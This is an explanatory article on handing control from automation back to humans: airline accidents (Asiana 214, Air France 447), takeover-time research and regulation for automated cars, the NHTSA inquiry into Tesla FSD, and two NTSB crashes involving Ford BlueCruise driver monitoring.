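About 35 seconds before impact, at 500 feet, a pilot who glanced at the speed would have seen the correct value, 137 knots. But the engines were at idle, the speed was still falling, and the aircraft was sinking at about 1,200 feet per minute when it needed about 700. At 200 feet, with some 16 seconds left, the speed was about 120 knots and the crew realized they were low and slow. They did not try to abandon the landing until they were below 100 feet. The speed fell to about 103 knots before the aircraft hit the seawall.

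The NTSB included the unintended loss of automatic speed control in its probable cause, along with the poorly managed descent, inadequate monitoring of airspeed and the late decision to abandon the landing. It listed the automation's complexity and Boeing's and Asiana's inadequate explanations of it as contributing factors.

### Over the Atlantic, 2009

Air France flight 447 began with a sudden handback of control. On June 1, 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, leaving two copilots to fly by hand at 35,000 feet, at night and in turbulence. The final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, gives this sequence:

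| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 02:02 | The captain leaves the cockpit to rest |
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, and the copilot flying pulls the nose up |
| 02:10:51 | A stall warning starts and continues for 54 seconds |
| About 02:11:40 | The captain returns |
| 02:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The copilot at the controls mostly held the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, stalled and fell, at more than 10,000 feet per minute by the end. Everyone aboard died. The crew never mentioned the stall warning. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* quotes the BEA's conclusion that failed attempts to understand the situation and the breakdown of teamwork made each other worse until there was a "total loss of cognitive control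 of the situation".

When the airspeed readings became unreliable, the flight controls switched to a backup mode without the usual protection against stalling. The copilot who was not flying read this change aloud, so he had noticed it. It is unknown whether either pilot understood that the aircraft could now stall.

Other cues were missing or misleading. The cockpit had no display of the wings' angle to the air. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the angle readings as invalid. Lowering the nose, which was the right response, could therefore make the warning start again. The BEA thought the flight director might have encouraged the nose-up inputs when its bars reappeared.

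### Lack of awareness or lack of skill?

People often cite these accidents together as evidence that pilots have lost either awareness or flying skills. The two explanations call for different remedies. A pilot who doesn't know the aircraft has stalled needs better information or practice in recognizing stalls, while one who knows but handles the controls badly needs practice in flying.

Manual flying skill had little to do with the Strasbourg crash, because the autopilot was flying until impact. The crew had normal controls and almost a minute to stop the descent, but they were unaware of the aircraft's path and perhaps of the autopilot's mode.

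The pilot's false belief about the autothrottle explains only part of the San Francisco crash. It accounts for why he left the levers at idle, but not for why the aircraft was too high to begin with or why nobody in the cockpit reacted to the falling speed, which was in plain view. The NTSB also cited fatigue and the pilot's inadequate training in visual approaches. With more practice at managing thrust by hand, he might have checked the speed regardless of what he believed about the automation. We can't tell from the NTSB's report how much each of these causes contributed.

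The Air France case is the hardest to explain. The BEA described the first inputs as excessive, and the copilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, which suggests a lack of skill. But surprise could have produced the same inputs, and the minutes of nose-up commands that followed make most sense if the pilot did not know he was in a stall. The BEA also considered it possible that he thought the aircraft was flying too fast. The recorders captured his control inputs and words, but neither reliably shows what he believed.

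### What changed afterward

Airlines commonly require pilots to call out mode changes, reading each new mode aloud from the main flight display so that both pilots know about it. The procedure works only if they look at the display. In a survey of 276 US airline pilots, published by AeroSafety World (2010), only 20% said they checked the automation mode at least 86% of the time after an interruption. About 38% said they did so less than half the time. Pilots probably check less often than they report.

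In an eye-tracking study in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, pilots watched basic readings such as speed and altitude far more than the mode indications (planned in Mumaw, 2000; reported in Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, 2007). They often failed to notice automatic mode changes, and some who did look at an indication did not work out what it meant for the aircraft. Reading a mode aloud may not help much if the pilot doesn't understand it.

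Display changes depend less on pilots' discipline. In *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993), the Commission of Investigation asked for the A320's main flight display to show the selected vertical speed or angle, and for the control panel to show an unambiguous number. According to the FAA, a vertical speed of 3,300 feet per minute now appears as "-3300", which pilots are unlikely to mistake for "-3.3". This seems an obvious improvement, but there is no good measure of how many errors it has prevented. Repeating Johnson and Pritchett's experiment with the old and new displays would have tested the change directly.

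The ground proximity warning system has the best evidence of reducing accidents, though it does nothing for mode awareness. It sounds an alarm when an aircraft is about to fly into terrain, whatever the reason. US airlines had to install it in the mid-1970s. In the five years before that, they averaged 2.8 such crashes a year. By the FAA's figures, they had only three from 1979 to 1989. The fall is large, though other safety improvements may account for part of it. Air Inter had not fitted the device to its A320s, partly because early versions gave too many false alarms. The Commission calculated that it would have sounded about 18 seconds before the Strasbourg crash. An average crew would have needed about 13 seconds to react and stop the descent, though the Commission warned that crews sometimes dismiss such alarms.

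Training and staffing changed too. From April 1992, Air Inter stopped pairing two pilots who were both new to the A320. After the San Francisco accident, the NTSB recommended more manual flying at Asiana and clearer training on when the 777's autothrottle will not protect airspeed. After Air France 447, US and European regulators required airline pilots to practice recognizing and recovering from stalls. These measures address plausible causes, but accidents of this kind are now so rare that it is hard to tell from crash statistics whether the measures work.

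### Flying with one pilot resting

Some manufacturers and airlines would like to let one of two pilots rest during cruise while the other flies alone. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of the idea, which it calls extended minimum-crew operations. The study concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, nobody could adequately show such flights to be as safe as flights with two pilots on duty. The risks included a lone pilot becoming drowsy or incapacitated, or making mistakes with nobody there to catch them.

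Bringing the second pilot back creates its own problems. The study drew attention to sleep inertia, the grogginess and impaired thinking that follow waking. A pilot who has just woken may be of little use in the first minutes of an emergency, so the one at the controls would have to manage alone at first. The resting pilot also has to learn what the aircraft is doing and what has already gone wrong. The captain of Air France 447 returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, and two colleagues were there to brief him. He had less than three minutes before the crash and did not identify the stall in time.

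## What happens when a car hands control back to its driver

When a car on a motorway signals its driver to take over, the driver may have ten seconds or less to respond. That is far less time than the captain of Air France 447 had, though a road is usually easier to assess than a stalled airliner at night. Engineers call this signal a takeover request. The time budget is the time between the request and the hazard or limit that prompted it. Takeover time is how long the driver takes to make a first control action, counted from the request or, if there is none, from the start of the critical event.

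### From the request to steady driving

Suppose a driver in a Level 3 car is reading a message on a phone when the car detects a crash blocking its lane. The car beeps and displays a request to take over. The driver has to notice the signal, understand it, put down the phone, look at the road, and return both hands to the wheel and both feet to the pedals. The driver then has to find the obstacle, judge how fast the gap is closing, check whether anyone is in the next lane, and choose between braking and steering. Even after the first action, bringing the car back to a steady course takes some time.

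These steps overlap, and researchers can time only some of them. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) lists four common measures: when the driver's gaze first moves, when it reaches the road, when the hands reach the wheel and when the driver intervenes. None of these shows when the driver has understood the scene.

When a car hands back control, the driver can easily take hold of the wheel before understanding what to do. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) distinguishes motor readiness, when the driver starts to control the car physically, from conscious control, when the driver starts to steer or brake deliberately. Two experiments cited in the paper found that the time to motor readiness hardly changed between takeover scenarios, perhaps because the movement is largely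 a reflex. A complicated scene presumably takes longer to understand, so drivers would spend longest holding the wheel without knowing what to do in the situations where that is most dangerous.

Liang and colleagues end takeover time at the driver's first conscious input. Experimenters usually detect that input with a threshold, such as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. A startled jerk of the wheel can meet that threshold as easily as a considered lane change. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which short time budgets or high workload led drivers to respond quickly but hazardously, with severe braking or steering. A short takeover time can therefore overstate how ready the driver was.

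What the driver has to understand also depends on the event. *Driver Situation Awareness for Regaining Control from Conditionally Automated Vehicles* (2025), a review of 34 experiments, identifies 23 factors that influence awareness during a takeover, including the system's design, the driver's characteristics and the task the driver was doing beforehand.

### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues gathered 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, which yielded 520 average takeover times. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Near the bottom of the range, people had to brake as soon as a red stop sign appeared, while at the top, the car gave them a 60-second countdown. The mean therefore depends on which experiments researchers happened to run and is not a constant of human drivers.

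The team analyzed the data in three ways. First, they took pairs of conditions from the same experiment that differed in one respect and averaged the differences in takeover time, in seconds. This gives the best evidence of cause and effect, but each comparison used only 4 to 17 studies. Second, they correlated 18 features of the experiments with takeover time across all the data, which uses far more information but can mislead. For example, drivers seemed to respond faster when the required response was more complex, probably because experimenters tended to demand complex responses in urgent situations. Third, they fitted a mixed-effects model, which estimates the effect of each feature with the others held constant and allows for unexplained differences between studies.

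The model's estimated takeover time was 2.15 seconds in the baseline case, in which a car at Level 3 or above made an urgent request with a sound. The driver was doing a visual task without a handheld device and had no other traffic to consider.

| Change | Average difference within experiments | Difference from the model |
|---|---|---|
| More time or less urgency | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
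| Doing a visual task hands-free | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Having other traffic to consider | +0.49 s | +0.43 s |
| Hearing a sound as well as or instead of seeing a signal | −1.41 s | −0.51 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s | Not estimated |

The signs all agree, but the model's effects are much smaller for handheld devices and sounds. One likely reason is that everyone hurries in the urgent baseline. The model's effects also multiply rather than add. Holding a device multiplies takeover time by about 1.26, and having to consider traffic multiplies it by about 1.20, so a driver facing both would take about 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 ≈ 3.25 seconds.

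The handheld device probably matters so much because the driver has to put it down. In a separate experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, moving the arms into a driving position took longer than perceiving and processing the request, especially when the arms had far to go. Tasks that were only auditory or mentally demanding had no significant effect on takeover time. Vibration and sound had about the same advantage over a purely visual signal, which a driver looking at a screen may miss. Each of these signal comparisons drew on five or fewer experiments.

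Zhang and colleagues distinguish a driver's ability to respond quickly from the motivation to do so. Given more time, people check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before taking control. In an earlier review by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers took over in an average of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds when they had 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds to respond. The drivers with 3 seconds were faster because they had to be, not because they were more capable. Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers should aim to give drivers enough time rather than to minimize takeover time, and the evidence supports them.

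Motivation may also explain why age had no clear effect, even in experiments that compared people in their twenties with people around seventy. Older drivers react more slowly in simple tests, but they may take over promptly out of caution or may get less absorbed in other tasks.

A later meta-analysis of 51 studies also found that alerts shorten takeover time and that larger time budgets lengthen it, though by only 1.8% per extra second. Contrary to the earlier result on traffic, it found that takeover times were about 11% shorter when traffic was heavy. Both results could be correct for different drivers, since heavy traffic may keep people alert before the request but give them more to check after it. The meta-analysis also linked shorter takeover times to sharper acceleration, more variable lane position and moderately more crashes. Urgency could explain that link, since it makes people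 hurry and also makes crashes more likely, but the link is another reason not to treat takeover speed as a measure of safety.

### What seven seconds allows

Many experiments use a time budget of 7 seconds. At 100 km/h, or 27.8 meters per second, a car covers about 194 meters in that time. Assume that the obstacle is stationary, that the car keeps its speed until the driver acts, and that the driver then brakes at 6 m/s², which is hard braking. The distance needed to stop from speed v with deceleration a is

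v² / 2a = 27.8² / (2 × 6) ≈ 64 meters

| Takeover time | Distance left | Result of braking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 111 m | Stops with about 47 m to spare |
| 4.7 s | 64 m | Barely stops in time |
| 6 s | 28 m | Hits the obstacle at about 75 km/h |

With a time budget of T, the driver can take over as late as T − v/2a and still stop the car in time. That is about 4.7 seconds here and 4.0 seconds at 130 km/h. Changing lanes can take less distance than stopping, but the next lane must be free, and the driver needs time to check.

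An average driver does well by this calculation. Zhang and colleagues' model estimates that even drivers holding a phone take over in 2.7 seconds on average in an urgent situation. But crashes depend on the slowest drivers, and takeover times have a long tail on the slow side. Across the experiments, conditions with longer average takeover times also had much more variation between drivers (a correlation of 0.82), so whatever slows the typical driver probably slows the slowest ones by more.

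The calculation also assumes that the driver's first action is the right one. Suppose a driver turns the wheel slightly at 4 seconds but only understands the scene and brakes at 5 seconds. An experimenter would record a takeover time of 4 seconds, which looks safe, but only 56 meters remain when the braking starts, and the car hits the obstacle at about 37 km/h.

### Matching the time to the driver

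If drivers and situations vary this much, a car could in principle vary the time budget too. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) tested this idea with 57 drivers in a simulator. The car drove at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway while the driver tracked a blue box on a screen and, in the harder versions, compared its position with earlier ones. Seven seconds before reaching a crash scene, the car beeped three times and showed a written request to take over. The driver had to overtake the crash and return to the right-hand lane. Each driver did this nine times, with three levels of traffic and three levels of difficulty in the screen task.

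Seven seconds worked less well in denser traffic, where drivers braked harder, steered more sharply and came closer in time to a collision. They also felt less satisfied, more at risk and more pressed for time. The harder memory tasks had fewer effects, but they also reduced the minimum time to collision.

The researchers then examined the takeover buffer, which is the time budget minus the takeover time. Buffers of about 5 to 6 seconds were associated with the best results for both safety and comfort, and the buffer that drivers said they wanted stayed fairly stable across conditions. The researchers propose setting the time budget by predicting a driver's takeover time and adding the preferred buffer. With a 5.5-second buffer, a driver expected to need 3 seconds would get 8.5 seconds, and one expected to need 6 seconds would get 11.5 seconds.

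The safety results can't show that a slow driver with an 11.5-second budget would do as well as a quick driver with 7 seconds. Every request in the experiment came 7 seconds ahead, so a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds meant that the driver had responded within 1 or 2 seconds. Quick responders may drive better for other reasons, or may have been in easier scenarios. To test the longer budget, researchers would have to assign different budgets at random. The best buffer is not settled either. In an earlier experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, drivers who could choose among 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds of remaining time preferred 4.

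The car can't always give the driver more time, because it would have to detect the hazard earlier. At 100 km/h, it travels 236 meters in 8.5 seconds and 319 meters in 11.5 seconds. A very early request may also seem like a false alarm if the driver looks up and sees nothing wrong.

### Predicting whether the driver is ready

An adaptive system also needs some way to tell how well a particular driver will cope. Watching hands and eyes is not enough, according to Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, who cite evidence that both are only weakly related to safe takeovers. They also note how hard the first few seconds are to predict. One earlier system classified aspects of takeovers with 83 to 96% accuracy, but another that had only a 3-second window scored 64% at telling good control from bad. (That score,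 called F1, balances missed cases against false alarms.)

Sun and colleagues built a simulated driver with three human limits. It misjudges the distance to other cars, with larger errors for cars farther away, it reacts strongly to objects that approach fast, and its actions take effect after a delay. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to train it to drive as well as it could under these limits. When a real person takes over, the system keeps many guesses about that person's limits and gives more weight to those that best match what the person does. It then uses these guesses to predict the next moments of driving.

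In tests with 41 people in a real vehicle linked to a simulation, this method detected more hazardous takeovers, and detected them earlier, than versions that didn't adapt. The estimated limits also rose and fell in line with eye-tracking measures. The method could help determine when a car should correct a dangerous steering movement. But it learns from the driver's actions, so it is less useful for deciding whether to hand over control.

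Signals from the body might fill that gap, but the evidence so far is not very encouraging. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) had 38 drivers take over in a simulator while doing nothing else, holding a conversation or doing a spoken memory task. The hazard was either a pedestrian walking into the road or a crashed vehicle blocking a lane. The researchers recorded heart rhythm, skin conductance and activity in the front of the brain.

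The type of hazard mattered most. Drivers took longer to deal with the pedestrian, and their maneuvers varied more. The other tasks had smaller effects on how people drove, and the bodily signals showed no consistent pattern across tasks. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that tasks without a visual or handheld element do little to slow a takeover.

However, some of the difference between hazards may come from the study's design. Azimi and colleagues timed the maneuver from the first control input until the driver had stopped or passed the hazard, and a moving pedestrian can require a longer maneuver no matter how ready the driver is. The simulator also recorded the car's movements only once a second, too rarely to detect differences of a few tenths of a second. The study gives good reason to consider the scene when predicting a takeover, but it doesn't rule out a useful signal of driver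 readiness.

### What simulators leave out

Of the 129 experiments in the 2019 meta-analysis, only five used a real car. A simulator lets researchers stage a crash safely and repeat it exactly, but nobody in it is in danger, which may make people slower to respond. Liang and colleagues compare the simulator results with 1,143 takeovers in real cars that four manufacturers reported. They calculate an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds for the real cars, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. If the people in those cars were trained test drivers watching for trouble, we can infer little from their times about how quickly an ordinary owner watching a film would take over.

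People in an experiment also know that something is about to happen. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same participants went through more than one condition, and people were about a second faster the second time they took over. An owner might drive for months before getting an urgent request, and simulator sessions are too short to reproduce the complacency that so much reliable automation could cause.

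The averages also leave out some of the worst cases. A participant who never responds has no takeover time to record, so the reported mean is too low. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results can't be used to estimate crash risk or to set a generally safe time budget. The direction of an effect is more likely to carry over to real roads than its size. It seems safe to conclude that holding a phone slows a takeover, but the delay on real roads may not be 1.33 seconds.

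### What UN Regulation 157 requires

Regulators still had to set numerical limits. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, a form of Level 3 driving. It took effect on January 22, 2021, and the treaty record lists 57 parties (United Nations, 2020). The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*).

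The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. The text published by MarkLines requires the car to suspend whatever the driver is watching on its built-in screens as soon as it issues the demand. This removes one distraction, but the driver can still be distracted by a phone. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must be able to stop by itself.

If the driver doesn't respond to a transition demand, the car brings itself to a stop in a minimum risk maneuver. It normally has to wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before starting the maneuver, but it can start at once after a severe failure. It then slows down with its hazard lights on, generally at no more than 4 m/s². When a limit is predictable, such as the end of a permitted stretch of motorway, the car has to issue the demand early enough to stop before that point even if the driver does nothing. At 130 km/h, the car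 travels 361 meters in 10 seconds and needs another 163 to stop at 4 m/s², so it has to issue the demand at least 524 meters ahead. At the original maximum speed of 60 km/h, that distance was about 200 meters.

No car can count on seeing an unexpected obstacle half a kilometer away, so Regulation 157 requires the system, rather than the driver, to avoid a sudden collision. While active, the system must manage all situations, including failures, and must brake or swerve by itself if a crash is imminent. In the usual experiment, by contrast, the car heads for an obstacle and only the driver can prevent a crash. Under the regulation, a driver who needs 6 seconds to take over should normally be safe, provided the car detects the problem. In 2025 Liang and colleagues gave Mercedes-Benz as an example of a manufacturer that allows drivers 10 seconds to take over on the road.

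Stopping the car also carries risks, especially in a live motorway lane. But it changes the outcome when a driver is asleep or confused, which a better takeover request cannot do.

### When no request comes

A Level 2 car has no such duty, because its driver is supposed to be watching throughout. It may still warn the driver when it is in difficulty, but only if it detects the difficulty.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating crashes in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, apparently failed to warn drivers in time that its cameras couldn't see well enough. FSD relies on cameras alone to see the road. Tesla began phasing out radar in 2021 and added software that is meant to detect when the cameras' view is impaired. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes in conditions such as sun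 glare or airborne dust, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. NHTSA learned of further crashes from Tesla's answers, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

For the driver, these were silent failures, or close to it. An alert just before impact leaves almost no time to respond, less than even the fastest averages in the meta-analysis. An attentive driver may notice the hazard directly. But a driver who sees low sun or dust can't tell how well the cameras are working unless a display shows it, and may reasonably assume that the car would give a warning if there were a problem.

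NHTSA's letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), says the drivers "may have been unaware" that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for stepping in. The agency asks Tesla how long the software takes to recognize poor visibility, how soon an alert follows, and how long after the alert the system disengages. With those figures, investigators could work out how much time drivers get to take over.

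Electrek (2026) reports that in 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and that NHTSA has asked why. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled, people responded to purely visual takeover requests about 1.4 seconds later than to ones with sound. A milder alert might still make sense if the old one sounded so often that drivers ignored it, but Tesla would need data on real drivers to show that.

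NHTSA opened its inquiry in October 2024. In March 2026 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which is more detailed and covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. The agency was also looking at six more incidents. In August, it gave Tesla until September 23 to answer eight of its questions (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still under way.

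Nine crashes can't show how often the software fails, particularly since NHTSA believes gaps in Tesla's data may have caused under-reporting. Tesla started work on better detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In the other six, safety would still have depended on the driver watching the road and being able to see the hazard in time.

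## How cars check that the driver is watching, and what the checks miss

The driver of a Level 2 car has to notice hazards that the car misses, but people are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails. Manufacturers install driver monitoring systems, which use steering force, head position or gaze to infer whether drivers are paying attention, and warn those who aren't. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes in which the monitoring system worked as designed and the driver still hit a stationary car.

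### Hands, heads and eyes

The simplest systems measure the slight twist, or torque, that a driver's hands put on the steering wheel, and warn the driver if they detect none for a set time. A driver can pass this test while reading a phone or by hanging a weight on the wheel.

Earlier crashes of Teslas in partial automation showed that steering-wheel torque reveals little about whether the driver is watching. Before a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, Tesla's Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected torque for a total of 25 seconds. In March 2018, a driver in Mountain View, California, was playing a game on his phone when his Tesla hit a crash attenuator, a cushion in front of a road barrier. After investigating these crashes, the NTSB pressed six manufacturers whose systems measured only torque to find a better method.

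A camera gives more direct evidence of whether the driver is watching. On the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, the car in both of the recent crashes, a camera on the steering column points at the driver's face. Software estimates where the driver is looking and assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windshield, the instrument panel or the central screen. It counts the driver as attentive only when the gaze is assigned to the windshield. The estimate can be off by up to 4.1 degrees, or about 2.6 inches at the bottom of the windshield.

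Eye movements are harder to track than head movements. Euro NCAP, a European car-rating program, awards safety points using its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), which separates "owl" glances, where drivers turn their heads, from "lizard" glances, where mostly the eyes move. A system that can follow only the head will miss the lizard glances. Dark sunglasses, a hat or a long fringe may also block the camera's view. The protocol allows such failures as long as the car notifies the driver within ten seconds.

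Precision also affects how often a system bothers people. Looking at a mirror is part of driving, so a manufacturer may want to allow more time for it than for looking at a screen. Seeing Machines' *European NCAP Driver State Monitoring Protocols* (2026) points out that the two are often close together, and that a system unable to separate them must apply the same three-second limit to both, which means more alerts. (Seeing Machines sells monitoring systems, so it has an interest in this argument.)

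### Ford's timer

Ford's partial automation, BlueCruise, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways. The camera is then the only continuous check on them. If the driver looks away from the windshield for five seconds, the car gives a visual warning and a chime, though the chime comes three seconds later if the driver is looking at the instrument panel. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration or similar cue, and finally brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop.

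After most glances away, looking back at the windshield for 0.2 seconds is enough to reset the timer. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.9 seconds, look back for 0.2 and repeat this indefinitely without an alert, with eyes off the road 96% of the time.

### San Antonio, February 2024

At 9:48 p.m. on February 24, 2024, a Mach-E in hands-free mode was traveling at about 75 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. A Honda had stopped in its lane, for reasons the NTSB could not establish. The Ford hit it without braking or steering, and the Honda's driver died. The Ford's driver told police that he had been following directions to a charging station. The monitoring system had recorded where he looked in the last five seconds:

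| Seconds before impact | Gaze | Duration | Distance traveled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen | 1.4 s | 47 m |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 13 m |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen | 1.6 s | 53 m |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 13 m |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen | 1.0 s | 33 m |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s | 7 m |

He looked at the screen for four of the five seconds. Each glance at the road reset Ford's timer, so the system gave no alert and classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. All three screen glances were shorter than two seconds, which a study published by the European Commission describes as the most widely recognized limit for a safe glance away.

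The glances at the road were too short to be much use. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people watched brief clips of road scenes, only 1% of which contained a hazard. They missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. A stopped car on a nearly empty highway at night is about as unexpected as those hazards, and it is harder to recognize because from a distance it looks much like a moving one. The driver has to look long enough to notice its image growing, which is the main sign that it isn't moving.

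But Ford's system had already alerted the driver twice, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each time after his eyes had been off the road for at least five continuous seconds. At the second alert, the Honda was about 267 meters ahead on a straight, lighted road. If he had braked hard, at the 6 m/s² used in the earlier takeover examples, he could have waited about 5.2 seconds after that alert and still stopped in time. He had more warning than the seven seconds typical of takeover experiments, but the alert only prompted him to look at the road and did not warn him that there was anything to avoid.

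Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow, at speeds above 65 mph, for a vehicle that its sensors had never detected moving, because it might otherwise brake needlessly for a sign or bridge. The separate emergency braking system didn't detect the Honda as a hazard either. The NTSB concluded that the driver understood BlueCruise's limitations but relied on it too much anyway. However, the owner's manual gave only a general warning that cruise control does not prevent crashes, and didn't mention the 65 mph limit.

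### Would stricter rules have helped?

Euro NCAP defines a long distraction as a single look away of three to four seconds. It also counts repeated short glances as a distraction when the driver has looked away for 10 of the past 30 seconds. According to the NTSB, the driver must look at the road for two seconds to reset that count.

The EU has its own legal requirement, which has applied to new models since 2024 and to all new cars since July 2026. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) requires the car to give a warning at 50 km/h or more when the driver has looked at a low area of the cabin for 3.5 seconds. At 20 km/h the limit is 6 seconds, and difficult conditions can add 1.5 seconds to either limit. Manufacturers decide how long a driver must look up to reset the timer, but the system must ignore interruptions of up to 50 milliseconds.

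| Rule | When a warning is due | Last five seconds in San Antonio |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, 2022 | 5 s continuously off the road | No warning |
| Euro NCAP, long distraction | 3 to 4 s continuously off the road | No warning |
| Euro NCAP, short distractions | 10 s off the road within 30 s | Depends on earlier glances |
| EU law | 3.5 s looking low in the cabin | None required, unless the maker's timer ignores 0.4 s glances |

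Euro NCAP's rule on short distractions is its only rule that might have produced a warning during those five seconds. The NTSB estimated that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. It seems to have added the four seconds in the table to two earlier glances of five to eight seconds each. But the first of those glances was mostly over before the 30 seconds began, because its alert came 29 seconds before the crash. The driver is therefore known to have looked away for 10 to 13 of the last 30 seconds. That is still enough to reach Euro NCAP's limit, and there may have been other glances that the data do not show.

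However, the record does not show whether he looked at the road for two seconds between the alerts. If he didn't, the count would have reached ten seconds by Ford's second alert. If he did, the count would have restarted. In that case, if his second long glance lasted five seconds, the total would have been only nine seconds at impact, and no warning would have been due. If it lasted eight seconds, the total would have reached ten about 2.6 seconds before impact, when the car was 87 meters from the Honda and needed about 93 meters to stop.

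Under the three-second limit, the alerts for his two long glances would have come at least two seconds sooner, but the second alert already came early enough for him to stop. The reset rule probably matters more. If the system had kept warning him until he had watched the road for two seconds, he would have had a much better chance of noticing that the Honda wasn't moving.

Even under Euro NCAP's rules, if a two-second look clears the count, a driver can look away for 2.9 seconds, back for 2 and away again, and spend 59% of the time looking elsewhere without a warning. The protocol also lets a car suppress further distraction warnings for the rest of a trip once the driver has acknowledged the first, provided the car also intervenes, for example by making its collision warnings more sensitive. That may keep annoyed drivers from turning the system off, but it also removes the reminders for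 a driver who keeps looking away.

### Philadelphia, March 2024

Eight days after the San Antonio crash, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stopped cars on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia at 3:16 a.m., and both of their drivers died. This time the monitoring system recorded that the Ford's driver was looking at the windshield throughout the last five seconds before the crash, and it classified her with high confidence as attentive.

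An image from two seconds before the crash shows the driver facing forward with her eyes open and her forearms on the steering wheel. She is holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, that is mostly out of the camera's view. To test how the system would treat a phone held there, NTSB investigators put a man of similar height in a parked Mach-E and read the system's output as he looked at various points. When he looked at the top of the steering wheel, the system correctly classified his gaze as off the road. When he held a phone there and looked at it, the system classified his gaze as on the windshield, whether the phone was upright or sideways.

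The test involved one person in one car, but it showed that the camera could not detect this kind of phone use. The test can't establish that the driver was reading her phone. Her phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, and the investigators could not examine the phone for other activity.

She was also drunk. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per deciliter, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania law presumes impairment, and cannabis may have impaired her further. A drunk driver can look straight at a stopped car and respond too late or not at all. Ford had designed the system to detect distraction, not drowsiness or intoxication.

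Speed reduced her chances further. She was doing about 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The stopped cars could be seen from about 524 feet away, which is 7.9 seconds at 45 mph but only 5 seconds at her speed. A driver at 45 mph would have had about 6.3 seconds to start braking hard and still stop in time, while she had about 2.4. Another car swerved around the stopped ones just ahead of her and may have blocked her view, leaving her even less time. The NTSB named alcohol and distraction in the probable cause and speeding as a contributing factor, so we can't tell from this crash how much difference a better camera system would have made.

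A system that follows the European rules might also have missed a phone in this position. Euro NCAP tests phones held in several places on the wheel and in front of the windshield, but not in the central part of the driver's forward view. The European Commission's timer doesn't count time spent looking at the windshield or within 10 degrees of it, a margin that could include the top of the steering wheel.

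Even a sober driver with no phone can look at a hazard without responding. The NTSB cites a 2018 study by Trent Victor and colleagues in which some drivers saw a hazard but expected the car to deal with it. These drivers perceived the object and understood what it was, but wrongly predicted what the car would do, a failure of projection that no gaze camera can detect.

### What drivers do when nobody is testing them

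In naturalistic studies, researchers record ordinary drivers during weeks of normal driving, using cameras in the drivers' own cars or in loaned ones. The NTSB summarizes several such studies of partial automation, some of them four-week field trials. People handled phones and built-in screens more often with the automation on than when driving manually, and both their average and their longest glances away from the road were longer. In one comparison of systems from the same manufacturer, people did considerably more non-driving activities with a newer version that could steer for longer without interruption, which fits Endsley's automation conundrum.

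These studies avoid some problems of simulators, because people drive for their own reasons and get used to being recorded. But drivers choose when to turn the automation on, and they may choose easy stretches of road where they would have looked away more anyway, so part of the difference could come from the road rather than the automation.

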